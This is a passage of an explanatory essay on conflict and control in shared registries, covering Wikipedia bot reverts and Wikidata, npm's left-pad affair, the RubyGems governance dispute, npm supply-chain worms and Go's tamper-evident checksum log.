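The editions kept some control. An article can still contain its own link to another edition, which is useful when the nearest match is an article on a broader subject. Editors can also insert a command that hides Wikidata's links on a particular page. In 2013 each edition could decide whether to use Wikidata's other information, such as birth dates and populations.

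### Were the bots fighting?

*Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) is the best-known study of the earlier period. It examined 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010 and used *reverts* to measure disagreement. An editor reverts another by restoring an earlier version of a page. To detect reverts, the researchers computed a short code, or hash, from the full text of each version and looked for matching codes.

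On English Wikipedia, bots reverted other bots an average of 105 times each over the ten years, compared with three times for human editors reverting other humans. The average for bots was 24 on German Wikipedia and 185 on Portuguese Wikipedia. But bots edit far more than people do, and the researchers acknowledged that the higher counts did not mean bots fought more. On English Wikipedia, reverts between bots came to 0.2% of edits, while reverts between humans came to 7.9%.

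Their argument that the bots were in conflict relied more on the pattern of reverts. Bots typically reverted each other about a month apart, and some pairs continued for years. *Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration* (2024) repeats this finding and adds that some of these long exchanges went on without any human editor noticing or intervening. Bots also answered reverts more often than people did. On English Wikipedia, 46% of bot pairs with any reverts between them had reverts in both directions, compared with 9% of human pairs.

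Most of the disagreement was between bots that maintained language links. The articles with the most bot reverts, such as those on Uzbekistan, Estonia and Niels Bohr, tended to cover the same subjects in every edition, which suggested that the conflict arose between editions. Tsvetkova and colleagues therefore believed that Wikidata had ended it. But they could not test this because their data ended before the links moved to Wikidata. They suggested checking whether the conflict had continued among the bots that moved there.

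Geiger and Halfaker reached a very different conclusion. Both were longtime Wikipedia editors who had worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs the site, and Halfaker still did. They collected bot reverts from seven large editions up to the end of 2016 and investigated what the bots had been doing. In 93.2% of the 244,793 reverts between bots in English Wikipedia's articles, the other bot did not respond on that article. Only 1.46% belonged to exchanges of more than two reverts. Half of the English reverts undid an edit more than 138 days old.

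The researchers sorted the reverts by purpose using the short summary that bots leave with each edit. They wrote more than 60 patterns to recognise different tasks and checked samples of the matching edits. Two kinds of upkeep, correcting redirects and managing language links, made up 95.8% of the reverts in articles across the seven editions. In the English edition, they identified 1.39% of these reverts, about 3,400, as bot fights and left another 1.07% unclassified.

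Two bots can undo each other's work while doing the same job, as happened with Wikipedia's redirects, the pages that send readers from an alternative title to an article. In February 2009 an editor added spaces around the dash in the title of the article on relations between Japan and the United States. A bot called Xqbot then pointed an old redirect to the new title. Later that year another editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot updated the redirect again. This restored the redirect's earlier text exactly, so it counted as a revert of Xqbot, as did 24 similar edits to other redirects within minutes. The bots ran the same code, and each had correctly followed an editor's decision.

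Renaming an article could lead to many language-link edits in the same way. If someone renamed one of the 207 articles on Rome and someone else changed the name back, bots had to update the link in the other 206 articles each time, and the second round of updates could register as up to 206 reverts.

Addbot's 146,614 reverts are even less like a fight. Suppose someone wrote a short article about a village in 2009, and a bot added a link to the French version in 2010. If the next edit was Addbot deleting that link in 2013, the text would match the 2009 version again, and the deletion would count as a revert of the 2010 bot, even though that bot's work had been useful and was just no longer needed.

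The two studies count answered reverts differently, so their figures don't contradict each other. The 46% refers to pairs of bots across the whole encyclopedia, while the 93.2% refers to reverts within a single article. If Xqbot corrects DarknessBot's redirect on one page and DarknessBot corrects Xqbot's on another, the pair has reverts in both directions, although neither bot has answered the other's revert. Bots that maintain thousands of links will often do this without being in conflict, so the count by article is better evidence of conflict.

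### What Wikidata ended

The yearly totals also give some indication of what changed. In English Wikipedia's articles, reverts between bots rose from 13,512 in 2010 to 99,694 in 2013, and fell to 13,245 in 2016. In Chinese, they fell from 19,089 in 2013 to 196 in 2016. It would be misleading to measure Wikidata's effect from the 2013 peak, because the move itself produced many of that year's reverts. (Addbot's total is larger than the whole year's count for English articles, so it presumably includes other kinds of pages.)

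The number of bot reverts on English Wikipedia hardly fell compared with 2010. But language links accounted for only about 49% of its bot reverts over the whole period, and redirects, which Wikidata did not replace, accounted for 45%. On Chinese Wikipedia, language links accounted for 89%. Reverts fell most in editions where language links had caused nearly all of them, as one would expect if Wikidata made maintaining those links unnecessary. Every edition switched to Wikidata within a few months of the others, so the comparison can't rule out other causes. Geiger and Halfaker suggest that better rules for bots may also have reduced real conflicts.

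Geiger and Halfaker's figures leave some room for the original claim. They separately counted reverts that came within 180 days of the original edit and were part of a repeated exchange on the same page. About 16,500 of these concerned language links, or 3% of all reverts between bots in the seven editions' articles. They treat these reverts as upkeep based on the bots' task, which can be identified from edit summaries. But the summaries don't show whether two bots had different information about which articles matched, so some of these exchanges may have been real copy conflicts, which a central list would have ended.

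Wikidata certainly removed an enormous amount of redundant work, and that alone would have justified the move. It also meant that the 207 lists of articles on Rome could no longer differ, as long as the editions used the central list. The claim that it stopped a war between bots is much weaker, because most of the reverts were routine corrections to outdated copies.

### Three fights with different remedies

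Geiger and Halfaker did find real fights, and a single record would have prevented only some of them.

RussBot and Cydebot both sorted articles into categories. In August 2009, Wikipedia's editors decided to rename the category "Super NES games" to "Super Nintendo Entertainment System games". An administrator added the decision to Cydebot's list of instructions, and Cydebot moved the articles to the longer name. But the administrator had forgotten to remove an old redirect from the longer name to the shorter one. RussBot's job was to follow such redirects, so it moved all the articles back, and Cydebot soon moved them again.

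This was a copy conflict. The editors had made one decision, but the bots read it from two places, only one of which was up to date. If both bots had taken the category's name from the same entry, they would have agreed. RussBot's developer noticed the problem, removed the old redirect and suggested that Cydebot check for such redirects in future.

The disadvantage of a single entry is that if the administrator had typed the wrong name into it, both bots would have moved the articles to the wrong category without visible conflict. The disagreement between the two records at least exposed the mistake.

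In July 2016, AnomieBOT and Cyberbot II repeatedly reverted each other's edits to references. Cyberbot II was supposed to add links to saved copies in the Internet Archive to references with dead links. Because of a bug, it deleted part of the reference instead. AnomieBOT, which repaired broken references, put the missing part back, and Cyberbot II deleted it again. They reverted each other 41 times in four days on the article about the foreign relations of the Central African Republic, and 396 times in total across 15 pages. Cyberbot II's edit summaries continued to describe the deletions as rescued sources.

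A single shared record would not have helped, because both bots were already editing the same article. Optimistic concurrency control would have accepted their edits as long as each bot had read the latest version first. An invariant might have worked, such as a rule that rejects any bot edit that leaves a reference broken. Wikipedia could also have paused both bots after a few reverts on the same page. In practice, several editors complained to Cyberbot II's developer, who switched it off, fixed the bug and restarted it.

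By the tests used for the office calendar, this is a conflict of aims, because better information would not have stopped it and nothing was scarce. Yet both developers wanted the same result, and only their programs' behaviour conflicted. Anyone investigating a fight between agents therefore has to check what the agents' owners wanted before asking them to compromise.

The developers of Mathbot and the bots it conflicted with had more to negotiate. Mathbot updated lists of mathematics topics every day, and its lists linked to redirects and to *disambiguation pages*, which help readers choose between several meanings of a title. Wikipedia's guidelines discourage such links, so other bots replaced them, and Mathbot restored them with its next update. Mathbot's developer argued that the links helped mathematics editors organise their work. The other bots' developers answered that such working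 lists did not belong among the encyclopedia's articles.

The argument lasted two months and ran to 17,500 words. Mathbot's operator finally agreed that the bot would follow the guidelines in the public lists and maintain separate lists, with the disputed links, on pages for mathematics editors. The people involved had conflicting aims and ended the dispute by replacing one shared list with two, whereas a central record would have kept them fighting over the same page.

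### Who decides that two articles match

When the Wikipedia editions moved their language links to Wikidata, they also changed what a link meant. Before the move, each link was a separate statement in one article. An English article could link to a French article that linked back to a different English one, and the editors of each edition could defend their own choice.

Wikidata's items don't allow this. If the English, French and German articles belong to the same item, all three match one another. An editor who adds a 208th article to the item for Rome marks it as matching all 207 others. This makes the list short, but a single mistaken edit can now affect every edition at once.

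Tibet is difficult to link across editions. English Wikipedia has separate articles on Tibet, the geographic region, and the Tibet Autonomous Region, the political unit within China. Other editions divide the subject differently. If an edition covers both in a single article, someone has to decide whether that article matches the region or the political unit, because Wikidata allows an article to belong to only one item. The other English article then has no link to it. Creating a third item for the combined article would leave it without a link to either English article.

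The tests for copy and resource conflicts don't resolve this disagreement, because editors can know exactly what each article contains and still disagree about which ones are equivalent. The old design let each edition keep its own answer, while the new one requires a common answer. Editors can add a link by hand to work around the result, but they then have to maintain a local copy again.

The new design also moves some of the authority over links from the language editions to the Wikidata community, though no company or official has taken control. An editor who could once change a link while working in their own language may now have to argue for the change on Wikidata, where much of the shared discussion is in English. Anyone can edit an item, but people who can't follow the discussion have less say in the outcome.

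An edition can lose control of other facts in the same way. An editor of English Wikipedia had deliberately left the genre blank in the article on *Night*, Elie Wiesel's book about the concentration camps, because scholars disagree about the genre and Holocaust deniers call the book a novel to present it as fiction. A Wikidata bot, which treated blank fields as missing information, copied "autobiographical novel" from the Italian edition, and the label appeared in the English article's *infobox*, the table of basic facts beside the text. The editor struggled to find out when this had happened, because the label also showed up in old versions of the article.

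Even the simplest conflict, in which two copies disagree, can still occur because each article's title is stored both in its own edition and in Wikidata's list. When an editor renames or deletes an article, the software tries to update Wikidata, but this can fail. A report on Wikimedia Phabricator, where Wikimedia's developers track software problems, lists several causes, such as the editor being blocked on Wikidata but not on Wikipedia, or the item being protected against edits by that person. In one case, an editor deleted a page about the entomologist T. C. Narendran from Wikispecies, Wikimedia's directory of species, and Wikidata continued to link to it. Someone still has to notice an outdated line like this, although fixing it is much easier than fixing 206.

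### Storing rival claims side by side

Wikidata deals with disputed facts differently from language links. It can store several conflicting values and record where each came from. Vrandečić and Krötzsch give the example of Rome's population. Wikipedia's articles had different figures for it, even within a single language. Wikidata's designers did not want editors to have to choose a single true number, so they built each claim from several parts:

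- The *statement* gives a property and a value, such as a population of 2,651,040.
- *Qualifiers* add context. Here they specify that the figure is for 2010 and that it is an estimate.
- *References* identify the source, in this case Italy's national statistics institute.
- A *rank* marks the statement as preferred, normal or deprecated. Editors can prefer the most current figure and deprecate one that is unverified or wrong.

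If two bots import different population figures, each can add its own statement without overwriting the other's. Often the figures don't conflict once the dates are attached, because a city can have one population in 2001 and another in 2010. Where they do conflict, readers can see who published each number.

In the terms of the CALM theorem, adding claims is monotonic, since a new claim doesn't remove any earlier one. Choosing the best claim is not monotonic, because a better source may later change the choice. An infobox usually has room for only one population figure, so someone still has to choose, and the dispute can move from the number itself to its rank.

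*WiDiff* (Cortés, Ehrlinger and colleagues, 2026) extracted the changes from Wikidata's entire edit history up to June 2025, which contains 2.3 billion versions of about 121 million items. Its analysis of ranks covered about 31 million items, after excluding scholarly articles, astronomical objects and items that had rarely changed. Among these items, editors reversed only 0.07% of promotions to a higher rank and 0.14% of deprecations.

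This low figure may overstate agreement, because the study counted a change as reversed only if someone undid it within four weeks. On Wikipedia, half of the reverts between bots came more than 62 days after the original edit, so a four-week limit would have missed most of them. The low figure could also mean that few people check the ranks. Bots made 58% of the promotions and 21% of the deprecations.

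The stated reasons suggest that much of the activity is routine maintenance. Only 35% of deprecations came with a reason. Of those reasons, 19% were that an identifier now redirected to another, 15% that its publisher had withdrawn it, and 9% that a web link no longer worked. Another 5% were unreliable sources, and 4% were "conflation", the mistaken merging of two different things, so the question of what counts as the same thing arises here too. Only 4% of preferred statements had a stated reason, usually that the value was the most precise.

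The study did not extract changes to language links, so it cannot show whether the old disagreements between link bots continued inside Wikidata, a question Tsvetkova and colleagues raised.

Wikidata has rules to prevent such fights. People can edit it without an account, but a bot needs the community's approval. *Talking Wikidata* (2024) counted 399 bots, of which about 100 were active in a given month. *Approving Automation* (Farda-Sarbas, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) notes that bots make most of Wikidata's edits. Approval lets people question a bot's purpose before it starts, but it can't guarantee that two bots will work well together, as RussBot and Cydebot had shown on Wikipedia.

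### Strain on the query service

Once Wikidata had gathered so much information in one place, people wanted to use it for many other purposes. One popular project, WikiCite, added details of scholarly articles so that anyone could trace research by author, university or topic. Entries for these articles came to make up about a third of Wikidata's items.

Wikidata's editors work in a system called Wikibase. A separate system, the Wikidata Query Service, holds a copy of the data and answers complex questions, such as which cities are largest and how many people live in each. It runs on Blazegraph, a free database program whose developers went to work for Amazon. Bluerasberry (2026) writes in *Wikidata Graph Split and how we address major challenges* that Blazegraph has had no major update since 2015.

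The query service became overloaded as Wikidata grew. Wikidata's *New Database Back End for WDQS*, a 2026 proposal to replace Blazegraph, reports about one incident a week serious enough to affect the service's reliability targets. Developers also considered limits on commercial and other heavy users, according to a plan on Wikimedia Phabricator. Readers who agree about the facts can still conflict over the service's limited resources, and the success of the central record made this conflict worse.

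Wikimedia temporarily solved the problem by splitting the query service's copy of Wikidata in two, with scholarly articles in one part and everything else in the other. According to a log on Wikimedia Phabricator, staff switched off the old service for the complete data on 20 January 2026. The editing system was not split, so Wikidata still had one canonical state, but no single official query service could search all of it.

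The split put work back on users. Hanski, Crum and Taelman explain in *Observations on automated client-side query federation over Wikidata SPARQL endpoints* that it broke existing queries that needed information from both parts. People had to rewrite those queries, which required knowing what each part held and how to combine the results. Bluerasberry knew of no person or institution that was using the scholarly part after the split. Bluerasberry is not a neutral observer, having helped develop Scholia, a research tool that depended on the complete data, but is well placed to know what Scholia's users needed.

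The Scholia team got around the problem by moving to a complete copy of Wikidata, which the University of Freiburg hosts on a newer database program called QLever. Wikidata's licence lets anyone copy the data for any purpose. These copies don't bring back the trouble with the old language links, because their users only read them and changes are still made in Wikidata. If a copy falls behind, its owner can update it from the original without deciding which version is right.

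Copying the data doesn't give anyone a say over what goes into the original. Bluerasberry complains that for ten years Wikidata turned away new contributors, partner institutions and large datasets because of limited capacity, while nobody took responsibility for setting a date for a solution. A group with enough money could fork Wikidata and accept everything, but it would have to attract its own editors, and Wikipedia's articles would still get their links from the original.

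Wikidata now proposes to move the official query service to QLever, and Wikimedia plans to complete the change by summer 2027. In tests, QLever loaded the complete data and matched or beat Blazegraph on every target. A commenter on Bluerasberry's article warned that QLever had only about five reasonably active contributors. The commenter said Wikimedia should pay people to work on it, because otherwise Wikimedia could again depend on a program that its developers had left.

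## Package registries: one owner for each name

Wikidata can store two population figures for Rome and let readers choose between them. Package names can't work this way, because a program that depends on a package called *dates* has to receive one particular piece of code. A *package* is code that someone publishes for others to use in their own programs. A *registry* is a canonical list of names and what or whom each name refers to. The best-known package registries are npm for JavaScript, PyPI for Python and RubyGems.org for Ruby, where packages are called gems.

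A developer lists the packages a program needs and the versions it can accept. A tool called a *package manager* then does the rest, often on a server with nobody watching:

1. It asks the registry what exists. Tagwerker (2026), in *Rails World '26*, describes how RubyGems.org answers with plain-text lists, including one of every gem name and one of every version. This index handles tens of millions of requests a day.
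2. It chooses one version of each package, including the packages that those packages need in turn.
3. It downloads the chosen versions and installs them.

Suppose two strangers, Ann and Bo, each write a package called *dates*. Without a registry, one server might fetch Ann's code and another Bo's, so the same program would work in one place and fail in the other. A registry removes this copy conflict by giving the name to whoever publishes first. Ann and Bo still have a resource conflict, because they both want a name that only one of them can have. The registry settles who gets the name but doesn't remove that conflict.

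### When two packages disagree about a third

A registry also can't make packages work together. Suppose a shop's program uses *charts* to draw graphs and *reports* to print invoices, and both use *dates*. By convention, a change in the first part of a version number means the update may break programs written for the old version.

| Package | Versions of *dates* it accepts |
|---|---|
| *charts* 1.9 | 1.0 up to, but not including, 2.0 |
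| *charts* 2.0 | 2.0 or later |
| *reports* 1.4 | 1.0 up to, but not including, 2.0 |

Drawn as a graph, these dependencies form a diamond, with the shop's program at the top, *charts* and *reports* at the sides, and *dates* at the bottom. The package manager will find a combination that works if the shop can use *charts* 1.9. But if the shop needs a feature that only *charts* 2.0 has, no version of *dates* will work with both *charts* and *reports*.

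Every entry in the registry is correct, so better information wouldn't resolve the conflict, but installing a second version of *dates* might. Ruby loads only one version of a gem at a time, but npm can install both versions and give each package the one it requires. By the supply test, this is therefore a resource conflict, at least until *charts* passes a date in the new format to *reports*, which can read only the old one.

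Otherwise somebody has to give way. The maintainer of *reports* could release a version that accepts *dates* 2.0, but may be busy or may have lost interest years ago. The shop could fork *reports*, which means copying it and maintaining the copy. Since November 2026 Ruby developers have had an easier option. *What's New in RubyGems/Bundler 4.1* (Shibata, 2026) describes a setting in Bundler, Ruby's package manager, that overrides the version limits other people's packages declare. The shop can then decide which versions its own program uses. This helps if the limit was stricter than necessary, but it doesn't make incompatible code compatible, so the program will crash later if the limit was right.

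Versions also change between builds. If the package manager picks *dates* 1.7 on Monday and the author releases 1.8 that night, a colleague who builds the program on Tuesday gets different code. A *lock file* prevents this by recording the exact version of every package, so everyone installs the same ones until someone deliberately updates the file. It is a canonical state for a single project. It can't resolve the diamond, since it can only record a combination that works. It also relies on the registry to keep supplying *dates* 1.7. In March 2016, an old version of a package was removed from npm, and many builds that depended on it failed.

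### The kik and left-pad affair

The programmer Azer Koçulu had published a package called kik on npm. The messaging company Kik wanted the name for a project of its own. *How One Developer Broke Node, Babel, and Thousands of Projects* (mjtsai, 2016) quotes a post in which Koçulu wrote that he hadn't known of the company when he started.

Kik and Koçulu tried to negotiate first. A Kik executive later described the company's approach as a polite request, but JavaScript Weekly noted that the emails he published included a threat to involve lawyers. According to *A single Node of failure*, Koçulu quoted a price for the name, which Kik didn't accept.

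Kik then asked npm, the company that ran the registry, to decide. npm said its policy was to give users the package they would expect. It reasoned that many people who typed "kik" would expect something from an app with over 200 million users, so it awarded the name to Kik. npm called this an editorial choice and said that trademark law played no part in it. The old versions of Koçulu's package were supposed to stay available, and Kik was to publish its own code under a new version number, so programs that used the old package would have kept working.

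Koçulu instead withdrew kik and 272 other packages. He wrote that the affair had shown him that npm was private land, where companies had more power than people. One of the packages was left-pad, a few lines of code that lengthen text by adding characters at the front. Few developers had chosen it themselves, but widely used tools such as Babel relied on a package called line-numbers, which used left-pad.

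Shortly after 2:30 pm Pacific time on 22 March, npm began to see hundreds of failures a minute. Kik's builds were among those affected. Within ten minutes another developer, Cameron Westland, had published an identical left-pad as version 1.0.0. Many builds still failed, because line-numbers required exactly version 0.0.3 and npm's rules didn't let anyone reuse a withdrawn version number. npm broke its own rule and restored the original 0.0.3 from a backup by 4:55 pm, which ended the disruption.

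The broken builds and the loss of the name had different causes. The builds broke because npm's write rule let one author delete a package that thousands of strangers depended on. Koçulu could have deleted it at any time, even by accident. He lost the name kik because npm used its authority to decide who owned it, and that decision by itself broke nothing. npm made this point in its own defence, and the sequence of events supports it, since nobody had disputed the name left-pad. If npm had already banned deletion, Koçulu would still have lost kik, but everyone's builds would have worked. Letting him keep kik would have prevented this breakage but left other authors able to cause the same problem.

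npm promised to make it harder to withdraw a version that other packages needed. It also promised to put a placeholder in the spot of any withdrawn package with known users, so that a stranger couldn't take over the name and publish something harmful. Volunteers had already done this by hand during the outage, claiming some of the abandoned names with dummy packages. Many other package repositories already didn't allow removal, according to *A single Node of failure*.

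These changes were sensible, but they also shifted power towards npm. After npm ruled against him, Koçulu could apply pressure only by withdrawing his work, and the new rules took away most of an author's ability to do that. The freedom to copy code didn't help authors much either. The licence on left-pad let anyone republish it, as Westland did, but only npm could restore it under the name and version number that other programs required.

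### Who controlled RubyGems

Nine years later, the people who ran Ruby's registry fell out. The dispute involved the registry, RubyGems.org, and two programs that developers install on their own machines, RubyGems and Bundler.

Ruby Central, an American nonprofit founded in 2001, mainly organised conferences and helped pay for the registry's hosting. Volunteers did most of the work. *The RubyGems.org takeover* (Brockmeier, 2025) found that Ruby Central had a reasonable claim to own the operation of the registry, but found no sign that the maintainers had agreed to give it authority over the two programs. Ruby Central's 2021 merger with Ruby Together, a nonprofit that paid maintainers, didn't transfer control of them.

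In practice, the registry was hard to separate from the code. *RubyGems Fracture Incident Report* (schneems, 2026), which Richard Schneeman wrote after joining Ruby Central's open source committee, gives the most detailed account of the arrangement. The code was on GitHub, a site where programmers store and edit shared code. Members of certain GitHub teams could also change the running registry, and administrators of the whole account controlled who belonged to those teams. Five maintainers had that control. Marty Haught, Ruby Central's director of open source, did not, so he couldn't remove a departing colleague without asking one of them.

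In August 2025 two of the five, André Arko and Samuel Giddins, announced rv, a tool that might one day replace RubyGems and Bundler. Giddins was leaving his job at Ruby Central. Arko had resigned from a paid advisory role in June but was still on call for the registry. He had offered to do that work for free in return for the registry's access logs, which contain personal data, but Ruby Central refused. According to Brockmeier, Arko later wrote on his blog that he had wanted information only about companies.

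Schneeman reconstructed the next steps from GitHub's records:

- On 10 September, at Haught's request, Hiroshi Shibata removed Arko, Giddins and a third maintainer, Martin Emde, as administrators of the account and added Haught. (This is the same Shibata who announced the new version of Bundler.)
- On 16 September Shibata restored the three, and Haught kept his new access.
- On 17 September Haught met several maintainers. They objected to a Ruby Central employee holding such access and suggested that Ruby Central fork the code it needed.
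- On 18 September Ruby Central's board decided to remove Arko's and Giddins's access to the running registry and, for a time, their right to change the code. Haught removed them from the account altogether, along with Emde and David Rodríguez, the most active contributor to Bundler. Schneeman calls the complete removal a mistake.

Ellen Dash, another maintainer who lost access, made the events public the next day and called them a hostile takeover. Josef Šimánek, the last of the group who still had access, gave it up in protest on 23 September.

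### The reasons each side gave

Ruby Central's *Strengthening the Stewardship of RubyGems and Bundler* (2025) justified the changes as protection against software supply chain attacks. From then on, only Ruby Central's employees and contractors would administer the registry, and Ruby Central would temporarily control the code while it wrote new rules. Part of this was reasonable, because an organisation responsible for a registry should be able to withdraw access from people who leave, and Ruby Central had neither a procedure for this nor legal agreements with everyone who had access.

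But taking over the code went further than that, and it wasn't done well. Brockmeier points out that removing maintainers did nothing to stop strangers from publishing malicious gems, the problem Ruby Central had recently dealt with. Two weeks later, Arko discovered he could still get into the registry's Amazon account.

Many Ruby developers suspected that a sponsor was behind the decision. An anonymous source told the programmer Joel Drapper that Shopify, an online-shopping company, had pressed Ruby Central to take control. A board member wrote publicly of a deadline after which Ruby Central would lose funding. Ruby Central's *Our Stewardship* denied that any funding was conditional on the changes, and two Shopify employees told a former colleague that the company had made no such threat. Schneeman found that Haught was already planning in August to remove Arko, before the conference meeting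 at which the pressure supposedly began. This weakens the sponsor theory but doesn't disprove it, because a sponsor could still have pushed Ruby Central to carry out an existing plan.

The removed maintainers answered that Ruby Central had taken something it never owned. Arko told Brockmeier that Ruby Central could have used the "Fork" button at any time to get complete control over its own copy. In *Four months of Ruby Central moving Ruby backward* (Arko, 2026), he wrote that Ruby Central had paid for only a few percent of the work on the projects.

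On 17 October 2025 the team that develops Ruby, led by the language's creator, Yukihiro Matsumoto, took over the code of RubyGems and Bundler. Cureton, in *Ruby Central Statement on RubyGems & Bundler*, said that Ruby Central would share management of the two programs and continue to own and operate the registry. Nobody had consulted the removed maintainers, but Arko (2025) announced that they were prepared to transfer their interests in the programs to Matsumoto so that the code and the legal rights would be in one place.

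### Forking a registry

In October 2025, Arko (2025) announced gem.coop, a rival server run by the removed maintainers. It copies every gem from RubyGems.org as its author publishes it, and a developer can switch to gem.coop by changing one line in a project's settings.

The copy would let developers keep downloading the gems they already use if RubyGems.org disappeared. It protects them much less against Ruby Central's authority over names, because authors still publish ordinary gems on RubyGems.org and gem.coop receives them from there. If Ruby Central gave a popular name to a new owner, a faithful copy would include the same change. gem.coop could reject the change, but then the name would lead to different code on the two servers, which is the confusion that registries exist to prevent.

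gem.coop avoids this clash with *namespaces*, described in gem.coop's *update #5* (2026). Each user or organisation gets a separate source of gems, so two people can both publish *dates* and users can tell them apart by the owner's name. The two registries don't have to coordinate, for the same reason that database servers handing out odd and even numbers don't. The shortage moves up a level, however, because only one person can have each namespace. gem.coop's *namespaces released* (2026) accordingly announced a policy on name disputes, and anyone who runs a registry of AI agents would probably need one too.

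Few authors had moved by early 2026. Hansen and Rodríguez's *update #6* (2026) reports 166 sign-ups and 175 namespaces in March, a week after the trial opened. Namespaces left the trial stage in June. gem.coop's volunteers also help run a grant programme. Perham's *Coming soon* (2026) reports that the programme gave eight Ruby projects between $2,500 and $20,000 each. Perham, who pays for the grants, promised another $100,000 for 2027.

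The threat of a fork didn't stop Ruby Central from carrying out the takeover, although everyone involved knew the code was free to copy. Ruby Central made concessions afterwards. In March 2026 its board admitted that it should have engaged the maintainers, and said that no single person or organisation should be a point of failure. In April Ruby Central disclosed that it was in "real financial jeopardy", parted with its executive director and invited the maintainers back.

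People leaving, public criticism and a shortage of money seem to have done more to change Ruby Central's behaviour than the rival server gem.coop did. Arko (2026), in *Ruby Central's Destructive Legacy*, counts nine of ten open source contributors and both major sponsors among Ruby Central's losses, though one of the sponsors, Shopify, has since returned. But the other, Perham's company Sidekiq, withdrew its $250,000 before the takeover, in protest at a conference speaker. Ruby Central also still has the address that Ruby's tools use by default and the accounts through which authors publish, neither of which a fork can copy.

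The personal dispute was still open at the end of July 2026. By Arko's account, Ruby Central was still threatening a lawsuit, had reported him to the FBI, and would settle only if he dropped his claims over the name Bundler and his past employment. Arko (2026) stresses in *Towards an Amicable Resolution with Ruby Central* that none of the three audits found evidence of damage. The board called the independent audit inconclusive because important logs no longer existed. Both descriptions can be true, and without those logs it may never be possible to determine whether there was any damage.

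### Registries as targets

Ruby Central was right that registries attract attackers, because anyone who can publish under a popular name can get code onto many machines. In mid-September 2025, the same week as the RubyGems dispute, a self-spreading program called Shai-Hulud got into npm. When a developer installed an infected package, the program looked for the developer's publishing credentials and used them to release infected versions of their own packages. It spread for several days, and GitHub, which owns npm, removed more than 500 compromised packages.

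A similar program called ChainDrop reached npm in August 2026. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reported more than 400 affected packages. A Russian news item, *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026), counted 444 packages and 2,212 malicious releases. The security company Aikido counted more than 1,300 packages, according to TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*. It is therefore uncertain whether ChainDrop infected more packages than Shai-Hulud, but it did hit very popular ones. *GitHub Account Breach Fuels Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (Underhill, 2026) traced the outbreak to a single compromised account. *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) warns that one stolen account can now lead to hundreds of infected packages within hours.

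The registry's central position helps such an attack spread. Package managers fetch new releases from the same place, often without anyone deciding to update, and one stolen credential can give an attacker access to every package its owner maintains. Central control also makes the attack easier to stop, because the registry's operator can remove an infected version for everyone at once. Without a central operator, somebody would have to find the owner of every copy and persuade them to remove it. npm therefore needs to keep the power to delete packages quickly, which it took from authors after left-pad.

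Developers can also protect themselves by waiting to install new versions. Shibata describes a "cooldown" setting that makes Ruby's tools skip any version published in the last seven days. It works only if someone else notices the attack within the week, and it can also delay urgent security fixes. A lock file gives similar protection if the project recorded its versions before the attack.

Better records of where a package came from don't solve the problem. In August 2026 attackers published ten malicious versions of a JavaScript tool. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) noted that all ten had valid *provenance*, a signed statement of which project and build process had produced them. Such a statement can still be accurate if the attacker has taken over the real project.

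The registry itself can also have weaknesses. ThreatRoundup's *One Push Key Was All It Took to Run Code on RubyGems.org* (2026) describes a critical flaw, fixed in November 2026, that could have let someone with permission to publish a gem run code on the registry's servers. The maintainers checked 29,100 recent gems and found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw, but they couldn't rule out earlier attempts because, once again, the logs didn't go back far enough.

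### A log that its keeper can't quietly rewrite

An intruder inside a registry, or a dishonest operator, could change an old version of a package that people already trust, perhaps only for one chosen victim. This would be worse than publishing a bad new version. The Go programming language has a defence against such changes.

Tournoij (2026), in *Dependencies should be fetched directly from VCS*, explains that a Go package's name is the web address of its source code, such as github.com/user/pkg. Developers don't upload packages to a registry, so users can read the same code that Go will install. On RubyGems.org, by contrast, the uploaded file can differ from the public source code.

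Under this system, Koçulu and Kik could each have had a package called kik at their own address, and nobody at Go would have had to choose between them. But whoever controls an address, and ultimately the domain name system, still has power over the names under it. Go also keeps copies of packages on an intermediate server, which protects builds if an author deletes the original.

Diamond dependencies are also easier to resolve in Go. If two packages ask for different but compatible versions of a third, Go uses the newer of the two. Incompatible versions have different names, ending in /v2 for example, so a program can use both.

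Go uses a public log, run by Google at sum.golang.org, to detect tampering. The log records a hash of the full contents of each package version, so any change to the contents would give a different hash. The package manager hashes what it downloads and compares the result with the log.

This would be little use if the log's keeper could change the entries, so the log also has a structure that exposes changes. Suppose it has four entries with hashes *h*₁ to *h*₄. The keeper combines them in pairs, using a hash function *H*, until one hash remains:

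*h*₁₂ = *H*(*h*₁, *h*₂)  
*h*₃₄ = *H*(*h*₃, *h*₄)  
*R* = *H*(*h*₁₂, *h*₃₄)

The keeper signs and publishes the root, *R*. Changing any entry would change *R*. Users can check two things without downloading the whole log.

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the keeper sends *h*₄ and *h*₁₂. The user combines *h*₃ with *h*₄, combines the result with *h*₁₂, and should get *R*. A proof for a log of *n* entries needs about log₂ *n* hashes, which is about 20 for a million entries and about 30 for a billion.

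A user who remembers the old root, *R*, can check that the keeper has only added entries since. Suppose the log grows from four entries to eight. The new root is *H*(*R*, *h*₅₆₇₈), where *h*₅₆₇₈ combines the four new entries. The keeper sends *h*₅₆₇₈, and the user checks that it and *R* produce the new root. If the keeper had altered entry 3, the check would fail.

A dishonest keeper could still maintain two logs and show one of them only to a chosen victim. Each log would pass both tests by itself. But the roots would differ from then on, so the keeper would have to keep the victim on the false log forever, and the victim would discover the deception as soon as they compared roots with anyone else. The protection therefore depends on people, or their programs, making that comparison.

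The log does little except limit secret changes. Google could still refuse to record a package or switch the server off, although users can turn the check off or get their packages elsewhere. The log also records packages without checking whether they are safe, so a release infected by something like ChainDrop would get a valid entry as a new version with its own hash. A log of who owned each name might have caught a secret transfer, but npm told Koçulu openly that it was giving kik to someone else. He objected to the decision itself, which a log would not have changed.

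## The domain name system: one root, delegated control

Go avoids disputes over package names by using web addresses, so the domain name system (DNS) determines who owns each name. The DNS is the directory that turns names such as www.example.com into *IP addresses*, the numbers computers use to reach one another. It is a registry for the whole Internet, but thousands of organisations each run their own part.

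### The file that every computer copied

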